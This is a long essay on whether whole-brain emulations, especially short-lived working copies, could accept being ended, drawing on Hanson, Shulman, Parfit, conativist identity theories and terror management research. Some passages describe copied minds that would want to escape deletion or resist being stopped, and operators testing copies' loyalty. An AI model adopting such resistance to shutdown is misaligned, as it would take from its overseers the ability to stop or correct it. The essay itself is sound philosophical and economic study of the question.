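# Inherited fear of death and whether emulated minds could accept being ended

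## Emulations, short-lived copies and the claim that ending is like forgetting

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The idea interests economists as well as neuroscientists because, unlike a human worker, a mind that ran as software could be saved, copied, run fast or slow, and stopped by its operators. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects that in an economy of cheap emulations, copies that last a few hours and then end would do most of the work. He also expects that the copies wouldn't mind ending, and would see it much as a person sees an evening they have forgotten.

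An emulation would be a copy of a human mind, and human minds fear death, so it might not be able to see its ending as Hanson describes. It is also unclear how anyone else could tell if it did. No emulations exist to study, so the evidence on both questions has to come from humans.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an "upload", which most writers now call an emulation, as software with human-level intelligence whose makers understand little about how the brain works. They would need a good model of the brain's small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) that predicts how each part changes as its neighbours act on it. They would then take apart a real brain, record the state of every part and connection, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compares this to porting a program from one machine to another, which a programmer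 can do without knowing what the code is for, provided she knows the language it was written in.

Researchers now use a stricter definition. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the brain by whatever means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for fear because a simulation might write calm sentences about its own deletion just because the diarist wrote such sentences, while an emulation's calm or panic would have to arise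 from the processes that produce it in the person.

To emulate a brain, researchers record its activity while the animal is alive, map its structure after death by slicing and imaging it, and fit a computational model to both sets of data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at the level of single cells. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest volume of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

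Fruit fly models show what a wiring map can and can't provide. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual insect that walks, grooms its head, turns toward a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains the method through an earlier model from Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley. The group started with a map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and firing threshold, because no one can measure these cell by cell, and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does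 in a live fly. Some of the model's other predictions held up in living flies and some failed.

A wiring map does not record how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or what happens when the brain releases a modulating chemical such as octopamine. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most current models still omit this kind of chemical signalling. The gap matters more for emotion than for reflexes like feeding. In 1994 Hanson expected that models that got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would go mad or attempt suicide. If he is right, a working emulation needs emotional machinery that functions properly, and its makers could not remove fear just by leaving out that part of the brain.

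*Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports on a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. Zhang and colleagues think the main barrier is measuring one individual's brain well enough, more than computing power. They expect human models to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistics and brain scans for the rest. A model that filled its gaps with averages might be a plausible human being but not the person who was scanned, which would be a problem for anyone who had chosen that person for an unusual attitude to death.

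### Copies, speeds and spurs

Copying a running emulation means reading out its state and writing it to other hardware. The two minds start out identical, with the same memories, and then diverge. A template is a saved state from which operators start many copies. It may be the state of a freshly scanned person or of an emulation that has trained for a job.

Hanson uses "spur" to mean a copy that an emulation makes for a short task and that ends or retires afterwards. The original is the emulation that the spur was copied from, which continues after the spur is gone. Ending a spur means stopping it permanently and keeping no saved state from which anyone will restart it.

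In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an emulation economy, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed over a range from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An hour of subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that a typical emulation would run at a thousand times human speed, and that most emulations would be spurs lasting a few hours. At that speed, a spur with one subjective hour of work exists for 3.6 seconds by the clock.

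Retiring spurs to low speeds, which sounds more humane than ending them, is very cheap but gives them little further experience. A spur that retired to a millionth of human speed would experience about half a minute in a calendar year, and Hanson thinks the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two. Faster retirement costs more, and the cost grows as spurs accumulate. Suppose an emulation at the typical speed made one spur for every hour of a twelve-hour working day and let each of them retire to ordinary human speed. After about two clock hours it would have a thousand retirees, which together would cost as much to run as one worker. Retirement therefore either costs a significant amount of money or gives spurs so little further experience that their situation is close to ending.

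### Why spurs would pay

Hanson estimates that spurs would save "a factor of two or three in costs". A rough calculation gives a similar range, though he may have calculated it differently. He supposes that emulations would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, so one that lives through the whole day uses twenty-four hours of computing for twelve hours of work. A spur that starts rested, works and then ends uses one hour of computing for each hour of work, so its labour costs half as much, or a third as much as that of an emulation working eight hours a day. Someone still has to pay for the original's sleep and leisure, but that expense is spread across the many spurs that one original can supply.

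However, whatever a spur has learned is lost when it ends. Hanson counts this loss as a drawback, and it suggests that spurs would suit routine work better than work in which experience makes the worker more valuable.

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this reasoning further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He starts from the fact that people work less well when they are tired, distracted or bored. If operators regularly save an emulation's state, they can find the moment at which it worked best. For each short job, they can start a copy from that moment, delete it when the job is done, and use the freed hardware for another fresh copy. If a job needs preparation, they can let one copy learn what it must, save its state, and start new copies from there to do the rest. Shulman thinks this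 might multiply output "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour.

Part of Shulman's gain comes from eliminating sleep, which the calculation above already counts, so multiplying his figure by Hanson's would count that part twice. Both figures are guesses. Shulman cites human research on long hospital shifts and on rest breaks during computer work, which supports the claim that performance varies through the day. The gap between a person's best hour and their average hour would depend on the person and the job, and no one knows whether a mind restarted thousands of times from a single saved moment could perform at its best every time.

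Short lives would bring other advantages in Shulman's account. Operators could train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best one as the next template and delete the rest. They could also test a template's loyalties thoroughly and then rely on every copy, since a copy that ends within the hour has little time to change its mind. Both benefits depend on operators being able to delete copies freely, without the copies objecting. Shulman acknowledges that emulations concerned for themselves "would prefer to escape".

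### The forgotten party

The comparison between ending and forgetting first appeared in a passage about financial risk in Hanson's 1994 essay. He imagined an emulation deciding whether to make a copy that might earn a great deal but would more likely run out of money and be "evicted" from its hardware. Many people would refuse because they would see the eviction as a death. Others, he wrote, might think it "not much bigger a deal than forgetting what happened at a party" after drinking too much, since they would lose only what had happened since the copy was made. This is the forgetting view, which holds that when a short-lived copy ends, the original loses the memory of some hours, and that this is not a death.

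Hanson predicted that evolution would favour people who think this way. Suppose, for example, that an emulation makes a hundred copies at a cost of one unit each. Ninety fail, and the other ten earn fifteen units each. The family of copies has spent 100 units and received 150, so it can afford more copies next time. An emulation that counts the ninety failures as deaths will decline the deal, and over many rounds its family's share of the hardware will shrink. Copying passes on values far more reliably than parenthood does, so the shift could happen quickly. Hanson also expected lenders to speed it up by looking for people with suitable values from the start.

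But competition in this argument rewards the decision to make copies, whatever the copies feel. An emulation that dreaded every eviction but still made copies would earn as much as one that did not mind, unless the dread made its copies work less well. Hanson's prediction is best read as a claim about which emulations would become common. It gives some reason to expect that copies would agree to end, but less reason to expect that they would be calm about it.

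By 2016 the comparison had moved from a failed gamble to an ordinary working day. In *The Age of Em*, spurs, which are copies that end after a short task, do most of the work. Emulations are comfortable making spurs and regard each one as a part of themselves that they "choose not to remember". The evicted copy of 1994 was unlucky and might have prospered, whereas a spur ends as planned however well it has done, and the original treats that ending as a choice about what to remember.

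The comparison with forgetting fits Shulman's restarted workers less well than Hanson's spurs. A spur leaves behind an original who goes on living without any memory of the spur's afternoon. In Shulman's scheme, a fresh copy replaces the deleted one, and between jobs there may be only a stored template, which is not awake and so cannot have forgotten anything. Shulman still borrows the party comparison, likening deletion to waking up with no memory of a night of carousing. Whether either comparison holds depends partly on who is supposed to have forgotten.

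### The fear that comes with the copy

Hanson's forecast rests on two assumptions that are in tension. The first is that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive. In *The Age of Em*, no one can usefully reorganize an emulation, and the only tweaks available are a limited set of crude changes, comparable to a drug or a lesion, made without understanding how the brain is organized. The second is that emulations calmly accept the ending of their spurs, or short-lived copies. But if an emulation keeps the mental habits of the human it was copied from, as Hanson also says, it keeps that person's response to the prospect of dying, because neither scanning nor copying would remove it.

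The spur would also find it hard to feel indifferent about being ended. Its operators chose its template because that mind was rested, alert and good at its job. The spur remembers the original person's whole life and plans. Until the copying, it had the same prospects as the original, and it may well have approved the arrangement then. Afterwards it finds that it is the copy, and that its only part in those plans is an afternoon's work.

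Hanson's answer is to choose the right people to emulate. In 1994 he suspected that ordinary human values vary enough to meet the demand without harsher methods, such as the equivalent of mind-altering drugs or torture, though he thought someone would try those methods if they worked. This leaves open how many people already believe that ending is like forgetting, and whether their feelings match that belief.

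### How much willingness the arrangement needs

Shulman and Hanson agree that wages for emulations would fall close to the cost of running them, but disagree about what this would require of the copies. Shulman expects the winners to be "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He argues that when everyone lives near subsistence, even a modest gain in productivity lets one family of copies outbid another for hardware. If deleting copies freely raises output several times over, families whose members resist deletion will end up unable to afford the hardware they run on.

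Shulman thinks this readiness could have more than one source. One is a view of personal identity close to that of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, not identity as such. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He concedes that this case ends with only one copy, so it does not show what those philosophers would say about two copies, one of whom has to go. The readiness could also come from devotion. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. She would get the same work done as a copy who saw ending as forgetting,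 but she would believe that she was dying and consent to it.

Hanson disputed most of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the gains Shulman describes are mostly available through property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, and better farmers displaced worse ones without needing any shared devotion. Emulations have an advantage over farmers because they can agree, before a copy exists, that it will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Hanson allowed that there would be some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but "probably much less" than a superorganism's loyalty would require.

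Hanson also thought that Shulman had underrated the drawbacks. If every worker is copied from one template, the workers cannot each adapt to their own jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned back into one mind. Pushing minds toward total loyalty would probably reduce other qualities, such as mental agility. Large groups in nature and business are rarely as unified as small ones, and he saw no strong reason why emulations should be different.

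Hanson has the better argument on the narrow question of group loyalty, since a spur need not love its clan or share its politics to do an hour's work and stop. But his farmers did not agree to starve, and they presumably feared starvation as much as anyone. The comparison shows that an economy can run on hard terms while the people in it remain afraid, not that spurs would be calm. A copy that ends when its money runs out resembles the failed farmer, but a spur that ends on schedule has done its job well and could go on earning, so it has more to object to.

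The two accounts therefore differ on what happens to a frightened spur. Shulman's system works only if copies are willing, since an unwilling one will try to escape. Hanson's can tolerate some unwilling copies, because the agreement is enforced and the consent came earlier, from a mind that did not yet know which copy it would be. How much that earlier consent should count against a spur that has changed its mind is a harder question than the economics. Fear adds policing and spoiled work to the costs of Hanson's arrangement, and the saving from spurs is a factor of two or three, which leaves limited room for either.

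## Deciding what would count as feeling the ending as forgetting

A spur that saw its ending as forgetting would believe that the original's life is a continuation of its own. It would feel no dread of death, which is the fear that comes, without any sign of danger, from understanding that one will cease to exist. It would also stop on schedule without resisting. A spur could meet some of these conditions without the others, so an operator who checked only whether spurs stopped on time would learn little about what they thought or felt.

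### Belief, feeling and conduct

Derek Parfit, whose view of identity Shulman drew on, shows that a person can believe such a view without being calmed by it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended the Reductionist View, which holds that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological continuity, with no deeper fact about whether some future person will be oneself. Suppose a traveller goes to Mars by teleporter, the destroy-and-copy machine from the survey of philosophers, and arrives as a replica. On Parfit's view, the traveller has lost almost nothing worth caring about. Parfit wrote that he could believe this "at the intellectual or reflective level", but he expected that with his finger on the button he might have sudden doubts and pay more to go by spaceship. He compared this to the fear he felt at a window at the top of a skyscraper, even though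 he knew he was safe.

Fear at a high window is at least partly cue-driven, a fast defensive reaction to a sign of danger, so it is unsurprising that an argument fails to stop it. A teleporter cubicle contains no such sign. If Parfit was right that he would still feel dread there, dread of death can also persist in someone who has what he considers good reasons not to feel it. A spur with his convictions might hold the forgetting view, yet still dread its ending and ask for more time when it came.

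Calm, the absence of felt fear, can also occur by itself. Suppose operators give a sedative-like tweak to a spur that thinks it is about to die. The spur feels little, but when a colleague offers it a way to keep running, it accepts without hurry or distress. Another spur might believe it is dying and be terrified, yet appear to its operators as a punctual worker, finishing its work and stopping on time because it had promised to or because its original would lose future contracts if it refused.

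Belief and calm together do not guarantee that a spur will agree to stop. It may be sure that it will go on as the original and feel no fear, yet refuse to stop for another twenty minutes because it has just solved its problem and wants to write down the answer.

Acceptance requires more than any of these alone. A spur accepts its ending if it is calm and has a settled view of the ending that it would endorse on reflection and act on.

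### The soldier's acceptance

A mind could hold that settled view without seeing its ending as forgetting. Shulman's soldier, for example, consents to die for her country, and if she is also calm, she has accepted her ending.

The soldier's attitude depends on different things from the forgetting view. If the operators tell a spur with each attitude, halfway through the afternoon, that nobody will use their results, the soldier loses her reason for dying, while the other spur has only wasted an afternoon. If the operators tell them that their originals have ended, then by its own reasoning the spur that expected to go on as its original now faces death. The soldier's reasons survive, provided that the cause still needs her and some other copy can carry on her projects.

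The soldier's attitude would not suit most of the work spurs would do, since few people would regard an hour of bookkeeping as worth dying for. The two views also differ morally. If the soldier is right about what happens to her, someone dies with consent each time a spur ends, whereas no one dies if the forgetting view is right. So finding that spurs accepted their endings would not show whether the economy was killing people.

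One spur might have both attitudes. Shulman thought the best candidates for emulation would probably combine productive skills, particular views about identity and particular values. Such a spur could rely on its commitment to the cause whenever it doubted the theory of identity.

### Parfit's sleeping pill

The closest thing in ordinary life to a spur's position is living through a half-hour that will later be forgotten, as Parfit had done himself. Some sleeping pills cause retrograde amnesia. A person takes one, stays awake for an hour, and in the morning remembers nothing of the second half of that hour.

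Suppose he takes the pill at eleven and falls asleep at midnight. At a quarter to twelve he remembers his whole life, but he knows that whoever wakes in his bed will remember the evening only up to half past eleven. In Parfit's terms he is on a psychological branch line, continuous with his past self but not with his self tomorrow.

If at a quarter to twelve he sees the answer to a problem that has been worrying him, he has to write himself a letter and leave it where he will notice it, as he would for someone else, because he will not remember the answer when he wakes. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

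Parfit used the pill to defend a claim about a harder case, which he called the Branch-Line Case. The teleporter copies the traveller without destroying him but damages his heart, and he expects to die within a few days. His replica, already alive on Mars, promises to carry on his life. Parfit granted that it is natural to think this prospect almost as bad as ordinary death, but denied that it is. He argued that the dying traveller is related to the replica much as the man awake at a quarter to twelve is related to the man who wakes up. Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, a handout for a philosophy course, adds that the idea of taking such a pill does not terrify people, though they might think it slightly better to keep the memories.

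The dying traveller is in nearly the same position as a spur. He shares all of his past except his last hours with someone who will go on living, and he is the one who dies. The pill-taker differs from both because nobody else is living his life while he writes his letter.

Parfit filled this gap with an imaginary physics exam. An examinee with fifteen minutes left divides his mind for ten of them, tries a different method in each half, then reunites his mind and writes out the better answer. In each stream of thought, he knows that the other exists but not what he is thinking in it. Parfit thought that this example of overlap, together with the pill as an example of lost memories, was enough to defend his claim about the traveller.

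That inference is open to doubt, because each comparison has a reassuring feature that the spur's case lacks. The examinee's two streams rejoin, so neither ends with its thoughts lost. The pill-taker falls asleep, and someone wakes in the same bed with the same brain. The spur's stream never rejoins the original's, and no one wakes up where the spur stopped.

Parfit held that a brain matters only because it carries psychological continuity, so an exact duplicate would be just as good. An emulation has more reason than most people to agree, because it remembers being a human whose brain was taken apart. If it believes it is that person, it already accepts that it survived without its original brain. But it could believe this and still not accept that its life can continue in a second mind that is awake at the same time.

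Parfit also limited his claim. He agreed that if the replica had been made forty years earlier and had lived its own life since, the dying man's prospect would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. An overlap of ten minutes or ten seconds would hardly matter. By this standard, ending a spur after a few hours would matter little, and ending one after several subjective years on a project would matter more. Someone who holds the forgetting view for Parfit's reasons should therefore mind being ended more as the task gets longer. If a spur were equally indifferent however long it had lived, its indifference would probably have some other source.

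### Blackouts and sedation

Alcohol blackout is a real case of the forgetting in Hanson's comparison with a drunken party. A person in a blackout can talk, walk and argue while their brain fails to store lasting memories. But most people in a blackout do not know it, whereas a spur knows from the start that its original will remember none of its work. So a cheerful evening during a blackout is not evidence of how someone would feel if they knew they would forget it.

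Sedation comes closer because the patient knows beforehand. Doctors often give midazolam, a drug related to Valium, before they examine the gut with a camera. Many patients stay awake enough to follow instructions but later remember little or nothing. Patients routinely agree to this, and few seem to think of the forgotten half-hour as a kind of death. However, midazolam also reduces anxiety and makes people drowsy, so patients may be calm because of the drug and not because of what they think about forgetting. The same doubt applies to sleeping pills.

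Asking patients afterwards does not help, because someone who groaned or tried to push the instrument away may later describe a comfortable procedure. Evidence of how people feel during such hours has to come from what they say and do at the time. The most useful subjects would be people who knew they would not remember and had taken nothing that calmed them. Parfit's letter is a small piece of this kind of evidence, though he wrote it after taking a sleeping pill. It suggests that he regarded the man who would wake up as someone worth helping, but we can't tell from it whether he was afraid.

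Forgetting an experience also doesn't change what it is like while it lasts. *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2014) describes another of Parfit's cases, in which a patient must have a very painful operation without anaesthetic and then receives a drug that causes amnesia. Most people would still dread the operation. A spur could fully accept the forgetting view and still object to a miserable afternoon, and its operators should not mistake that objection for a fear of ending.

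### Before the copying and after it

An original about to make a spur expects to carry on with her life, but the spur knows that it will stop. Parfit noticed this difference in his own thought experiment. He found his view easier to believe before he pressed the button, when he could look forward to forty years of life on what he called the Main Line. Afterwards, the traveller who remains on Earth has no such years ahead, and he must direct his concern back to the moment of division and then forward along the replica's life.

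Parfit expected this "psychological manoeuvre" to be difficult, so he did not count the difficulty as a sufficient argument against his view. That is a fair answer to a philosophical objection. But for anyone who wants spurs to be calm, the difficulty is the main problem, since every spur has to manage the manoeuvre within a few hours.

Shulman distinguishes an emulation's copy-descendants, who come from it, from its copy-siblings, who share an ancestor with it. Suppose an emulation makes a spur at noon and cares only about her own future selves. At noon she can be content, because the spur and the original who will go home that evening are both her descendants. By one o'clock the spur has no descendants of its own, and the original is its sibling. The spur's character has hardly changed since noon, but its concern for its own future selves no longer includes anyone who will survive.

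Shulman pointed out that the emulation at noon would therefore want her copies to care about one another. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably do best if B and C care equally about each other. This gives A a reason to prepare her copies, but it gives the spur no reason of its own to care about its sibling unless the preparation works.

An original may also be at ease before the copying because she mistakenly pictures herself as the one who goes home. If she makes ten spurs, eleven emulations will remember picturing this, and ten of them will find that they were wrong. Parfit's argument about division rules this picture out, since he held that when one person becomes two, nothing could make it true that she would be one of them and not the other.

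Alternatively, she may think of spurs as other people, whose endings are no loss to her. That attitude would make originals cheerful, but it is the opposite of the forgetting view, and every spur would inherit it. A spur would then see its original as a stranger too, and conclude that it is about to die to earn that stranger money.

Parfit's death seemed less bad to him once he stopped thinking of his existence as a deep further fact. He redescribed it by saying that no future experiences would be related in certain ways to his present ones. A spur could describe its own ending more mildly, because the original's future experiences will be connected in those ways to everything the spur remembers except its last few hours.

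He also reported that reviewing his arguments while vividly imagining one of his cases "stuns" his concern for his own future for a while, and he thought this would be useful to someone facing a firing squad. He did not say how long the effect lasted, but a spur needs to be calm only for hours, so even a brief effect might be enough.

Parfit warned that his theory might affect other people differently. If survival never involves the deep fact that people care about, a spur might feel better about its ending or worse about ordinary life. Parfit acknowledged that, judged by his earlier beliefs, ordinary survival is "about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica".

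### Whether the attitude could make itself true

Parfit treated his view as right or wrong regardless of how anyone felt about it. Other philosophers hold that survival depends partly on what a person cares about. If they are right, a spur that truly regarded the original's life as its own might make that true by doing so.

In *How to be a Conventional Person*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004) compare persons with nations. A nation consists of land, people and the practices that bind them, and without the practices only the land and people would be left. Similarly, they argue, a person is a conscious being together with practices of self-concern, such as anticipating certain future experiences and taking credit or blame for past acts. In ordinary life these practices agree so well that nobody notices them. They become noticeable in cases such as teletransportation, where there is psychological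 continuity without bodily continuity, and people can reasonably regard the person who arrives as themselves or as someone else.

They were replying to the philosopher Trenton Merricks, who had three objections:

- If practices settle whether someone lasts over time, they must also settle whether he exists now, which seems absurd, since nobody fears death from a change of paradigm. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept the consequence. They think it seems absurd only because a whole body of self-concern could not normally disappear in an instant.
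- A fully developed, conscious human organism is surely enough for a being like us. They deny this for an organism that has no concern for any future.
- Practices seem to need persons to carry them out, so persons cannot depend on practices. They answer that simpler forms of self-regard came first, and give apes and nut-storing squirrels as examples.

Spurs face a different problem. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller allow that basic concern for one's own future may be hard-wired, in which case no one can change it by adopting a new convention. They think concern for a future self with the same psychology but a different body is easier to change, so an emulation might well learn to care about versions of itself on other hardware. But a spur must also stop minding that its own stream of experience is about to end, and that fear may be hard-wired. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* similarly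 concedes that self-concern and anticipation do not seem to be conventions in any good sense of the word.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller develop the idea further in *Conativism about Personal Identity*. "Conation" means desires and similar states. On their account, two phases of a life belong to the same person when a suitable relation, such as psychological continuity, connects them and one phase cares about that relation in the right way, for instance by anticipating the other's experiences. They imagine Martha and Phyllida, who agree on every fact about the teletransporter. Neither is mistaken, but Martha will survive the trip because she cares about psychological continuity, while Phyllida cares about bodily continuity and will not survive.

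They also accept that two phases can disagree about whether they are the same person, and each be right by its own standard. Suppose an emulation at noon anticipates whatever will happen to any of her copies, but at one o'clock her spur can anticipate only its own next minutes. By the noon emulation's standard, the spur and the original are both her, but by the spur's standard, the original is someone else and the spur is about to die. On this theory, the earlier self cannot settle the question for the spur by contract or conviction, because the spur itself has to anticipate the original's future.

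A spur also cannot adopt the attitude at will. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller stress that people do not choose their desires that way, and they count a relation only if caring about it is compatible with ideal rationality and relevant knowledge. So a spur that identified with its original only because it misunderstood the facts might not qualify. On this theory, a spur that said it agreed with the forgetting view but could not anticipate the original's evening would probably be wrong about its own survival.

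*Assessor Relative Conativism* distinguishes the private version of the theory from a public one, in which a community's attitudes settle who survives. If a society of emulations treated every spur's ending as forgetting an afternoon, a terrified spur would be mistaken to think it was dying. It is hard to see why this should comfort the spur, and it would suit the operators very well.

The private version has a similar weakness. If a mind's attitudes help determine whether it dies, an employer could turn what would be a killing into memory loss by selecting or training spurs to identify with their originals. The requirement of knowledge and rationality rules out deception, but it does not clearly rule out such selection or training.

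In his 2010 book *Surviving Death*, the philosopher Mark Johnston defended a bolder view of this kind. He argued that there is no persisting self and that human identity is "Protean", so that a person's deepest concerns for the future determine in whom that person lives on. On this view, a truly good person, who cares about future people as much as about himself, survives in them. A spur would need much less, since it only has to live on in one person who shares almost all of its memories.

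In *Surviving Death, Again*, Johnston (2024) says he has changed his mind. One of his objections applies to theories in which backward-looking concern helps to settle identity. Suppose a spur ends at two o'clock, and at six the original reads its notes and comes to feel that she did the work herself. If her feeling can make the spur part of her, the number of people who existed at two depends on what someone felt at six. Johnston thinks it should depend only on facts up to two o'clock. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller could reply that persons can be counted only from the standpoint of some phase, but they would then have to give up an assumption most people would want to keep.

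Johnston's larger worry is about "personites", his name for the shorter stretches of a person's life. If a person is only a series of connected phases, these stretches also think and feel, and seem to have moral claims of their own. When someone endures a hard year for a later reward, the stretch that ends with the year gets the hardship and none of the reward. Johnston believes morality becomes unworkable if such beings exist. Spurs would make a version of the problem obvious, because a spur does the afternoon's work as a separate mind and the original spends the pay.

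Johnston now holds that a person is an embodied will whose persistence is a further fact beyond bodily and psychological connections. On this view, caring about the original would not make a spur survive as the original. Two emulations that are awake together and want different things look like two wills, so a spur that sincerely saw its ending as forgetting would presumably still be mistaken. The dispute between this view and attitude-based theories is unresolved, so a spur could meet any psychological standard of success and still be wrong about whether it survives.

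### Criteria for success

A spur that calmly and willingly stops for the sake of a cause, believing that it is dying, has the soldier's acceptance, and operators should count it separately. They could claim that a spur felt its ending as forgetting only if it met all of these conditions:

- It knows that it is the copy, when it will end, and that nobody will restart it from a saved state.
- On reflection, it believes that the original's life is its own life going on, and it looks forward to the original's evening much as it looked forward to its own evenings before the copying.
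- Its belief responds to the facts that ought to matter. It would think worse of its ending if the original had ended too, or if the two had lived apart for years.
- It feels no dread when it thinks about the ending, and its calm does not depend on a tweak that stops it from thinking clearly. A spur that holds the belief and stops willingly, but still feels afraid, has succeeded only in part.
- It stops on schedule even though it has a real chance to refuse. Asking for time to pass on an answer, or complaining about unpleasant work, does not count as resistance.
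- It meets these conditions itself, after the copying and until it stops, however confident the original was beforehand.

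## Finding out which fears an emulation inherits and whether they can be edited out

An emulation would inherit all the fears of the person whose brain it copies. Many of these are triggered by signs of danger, such as a snake or the feeling of suffocation, and a spur (a short-lived copy) could be ended without any such sign. But dread of death doesn't need one, and the spur would know it was about to end. Psychologists disagree about how strong this dread is and whether humans have a distinct fear of death at all. If the dread is inherited, operators might try to edit it out, but their chances would depend on how well they understood the brain, and they could have copied it without understanding it.

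### Alarms with nothing to respond to

Evolutionary biology gives the best reason to expect little trouble. Natural selection shapes responses to particular situations that an animal's ancestors met repeatedly. In 2005 Carlos Navarrete and Daniel Fessler, who study the evolution of human behaviour, illustrated this with Alaskan salmon, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?* Salmon leave the ocean to breed in streams lined with grizzly bears, whereas an animal with a general instinct for survival would stay at sea. Navarrete and Fessler concluded that salmon might fear predators but almost certainly do not fear death.

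If humans work the same way, a spur has inherited fear responses to dangers such as injury, suffocation and attack. Deletion would trigger none of them, because the operators would halt the program between one step and the next, without pain or a struggle for breath. Evolution also cannot have given anyone a specific fear of stopping while a near-duplicate carries on, because no ancestor was ever in that position.

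Operators could also prevent breathlessness without changing the emulated brain, because they would supply everything it senses. The human brain detects suffocation mainly from carbon dioxide in the blood, and an emulation's blood would be a set of numbers in the model. Operators could hold those numbers at resting values through the last minutes. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online forum discussion, argues more generally that whoever controls a brain's sensory inputs and blood supply has vast control over its activity.

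However, this argument covers only fears that need a cue. The psychologist Tom Pyszczynski once found a lump on his neck, and a doctor told him it might be lymphoma. He felt no pain and nothing was attacking him, but according to *Death Denial* (Parry, 2015), he thought only about staying alive by finding the best cancer specialist. The lump turned out to be a cyst. A spur that reacted the same way to the time on a clock would spend its last hours looking for a way to keep running.

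Dread might also create its own cues. Fear can speed up the heart and breathing, and some people find those sensations frightening in themselves. A spur's panic could therefore start with a thought and grow as it reacts to its own bodily sensations, even if its operators had removed every outside sign of danger.

### The theory that dread of death lies behind much of human life

Pyszczynski and his fellow psychologists Sheldon Solomon and Jeff Greenberg have argued since the 1980s that the fear of death is a major force in human behaviour. Their terror management theory draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). They hold that people's awareness of their own mortality could fill them with terror, and that people control this terror by believing in a culture that gives life order and meaning, and by living up to its values, so that they feel they will in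 some way outlast their bodies.

To test this, the three psychologists reminded some people of death and compared them with people they had not reminded. In their first experiment, municipal judges in Tucson set bail for a woman cited for prostitution. Half of the judges had first written about how the thought of their own death made them feel and what they thought would happen to them as they died. These judges set an average bond of $455, while the others set $50, the usual amount. The psychologists concluded that the judges had managed their fear by upholding the law more vigorously. By 2015 they counted more than 500 supporting studies in over 25 countries.

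If they are right, an emulation may carry more dread than the person it came from ever noticed. But it would also have an unusually good defence against that dread. Greenberg told Parry that his body will die but that his identity lies in his writing, his influence on other people and his children. A spur could expect nearly everything Greenberg hopes will outlast him to continue, because its original keeps the same name, family and unfinished work. That might comfort the spur more than any legacy comforts a dying human, though on this theory the fear would still be there whenever the comfort failed.

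Lee Kirkpatrick, an evolutionary psychologist at the College of William & Mary, thinks such a fear could not have evolved. He made the case with Navarrete in a 2006 critique of the theory and summarized it for Parry. The theory's founders believe that knowledge of death arose as a by-product of self-awareness, and that groups with compelling stories about an afterlife coped best and passed on their genes. Kirkpatrick replies that if self-awareness had brought a debilitating terror, natural selection would have eliminated the mutations behind it before anyone could invent the stories.

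Kirkpatrick's objection counts against a terror that disables people, but not against a milder dread. A mind that can foresee winter or a rival's revenge can also foresee its own death, and a species could keep foresight despite the distress it sometimes causes. Dread that arose as a by-product of foresight would need no purpose of its own, and an emulation would inherit it along with everything else.

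Navarrete and Fessler added that anxiety normally drives an animal to deal with a problem, so it would be astonishing if evolution had produced an anxiety that paralysed people until they found comforting beliefs. This may trouble operators, because a paralysed spur would do no work, but a spur whose anxiety worked as they describe would try to keep anyone from stopping it.

Fessler also argues that the effects of death reminders are not specific to death, because people defend their culture in the same way after thinking about other situations in which they would need help, such as building a house. *Unconscious Vigilance* (Holbrook, Sousa and Hahn-Holbrook, 2011) reports four studies in support of a different explanation, which needs no special adaptation for terror, forming alliances or managing uncertainty. If either account is right, the reaction would come from general machinery that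 handles many kinds of threat, and the brain may contain no separate fear of death for an engineer to find.

### What the replications tested

Hart (2019), in a chapter of a handbook on terror management theory, wrote that hardly anybody disputed that raising concerns about death makes people defend their beliefs. He thought the controversy was over whether death itself was the cause. In December 2019, a large replication cast doubt on the effect itself.

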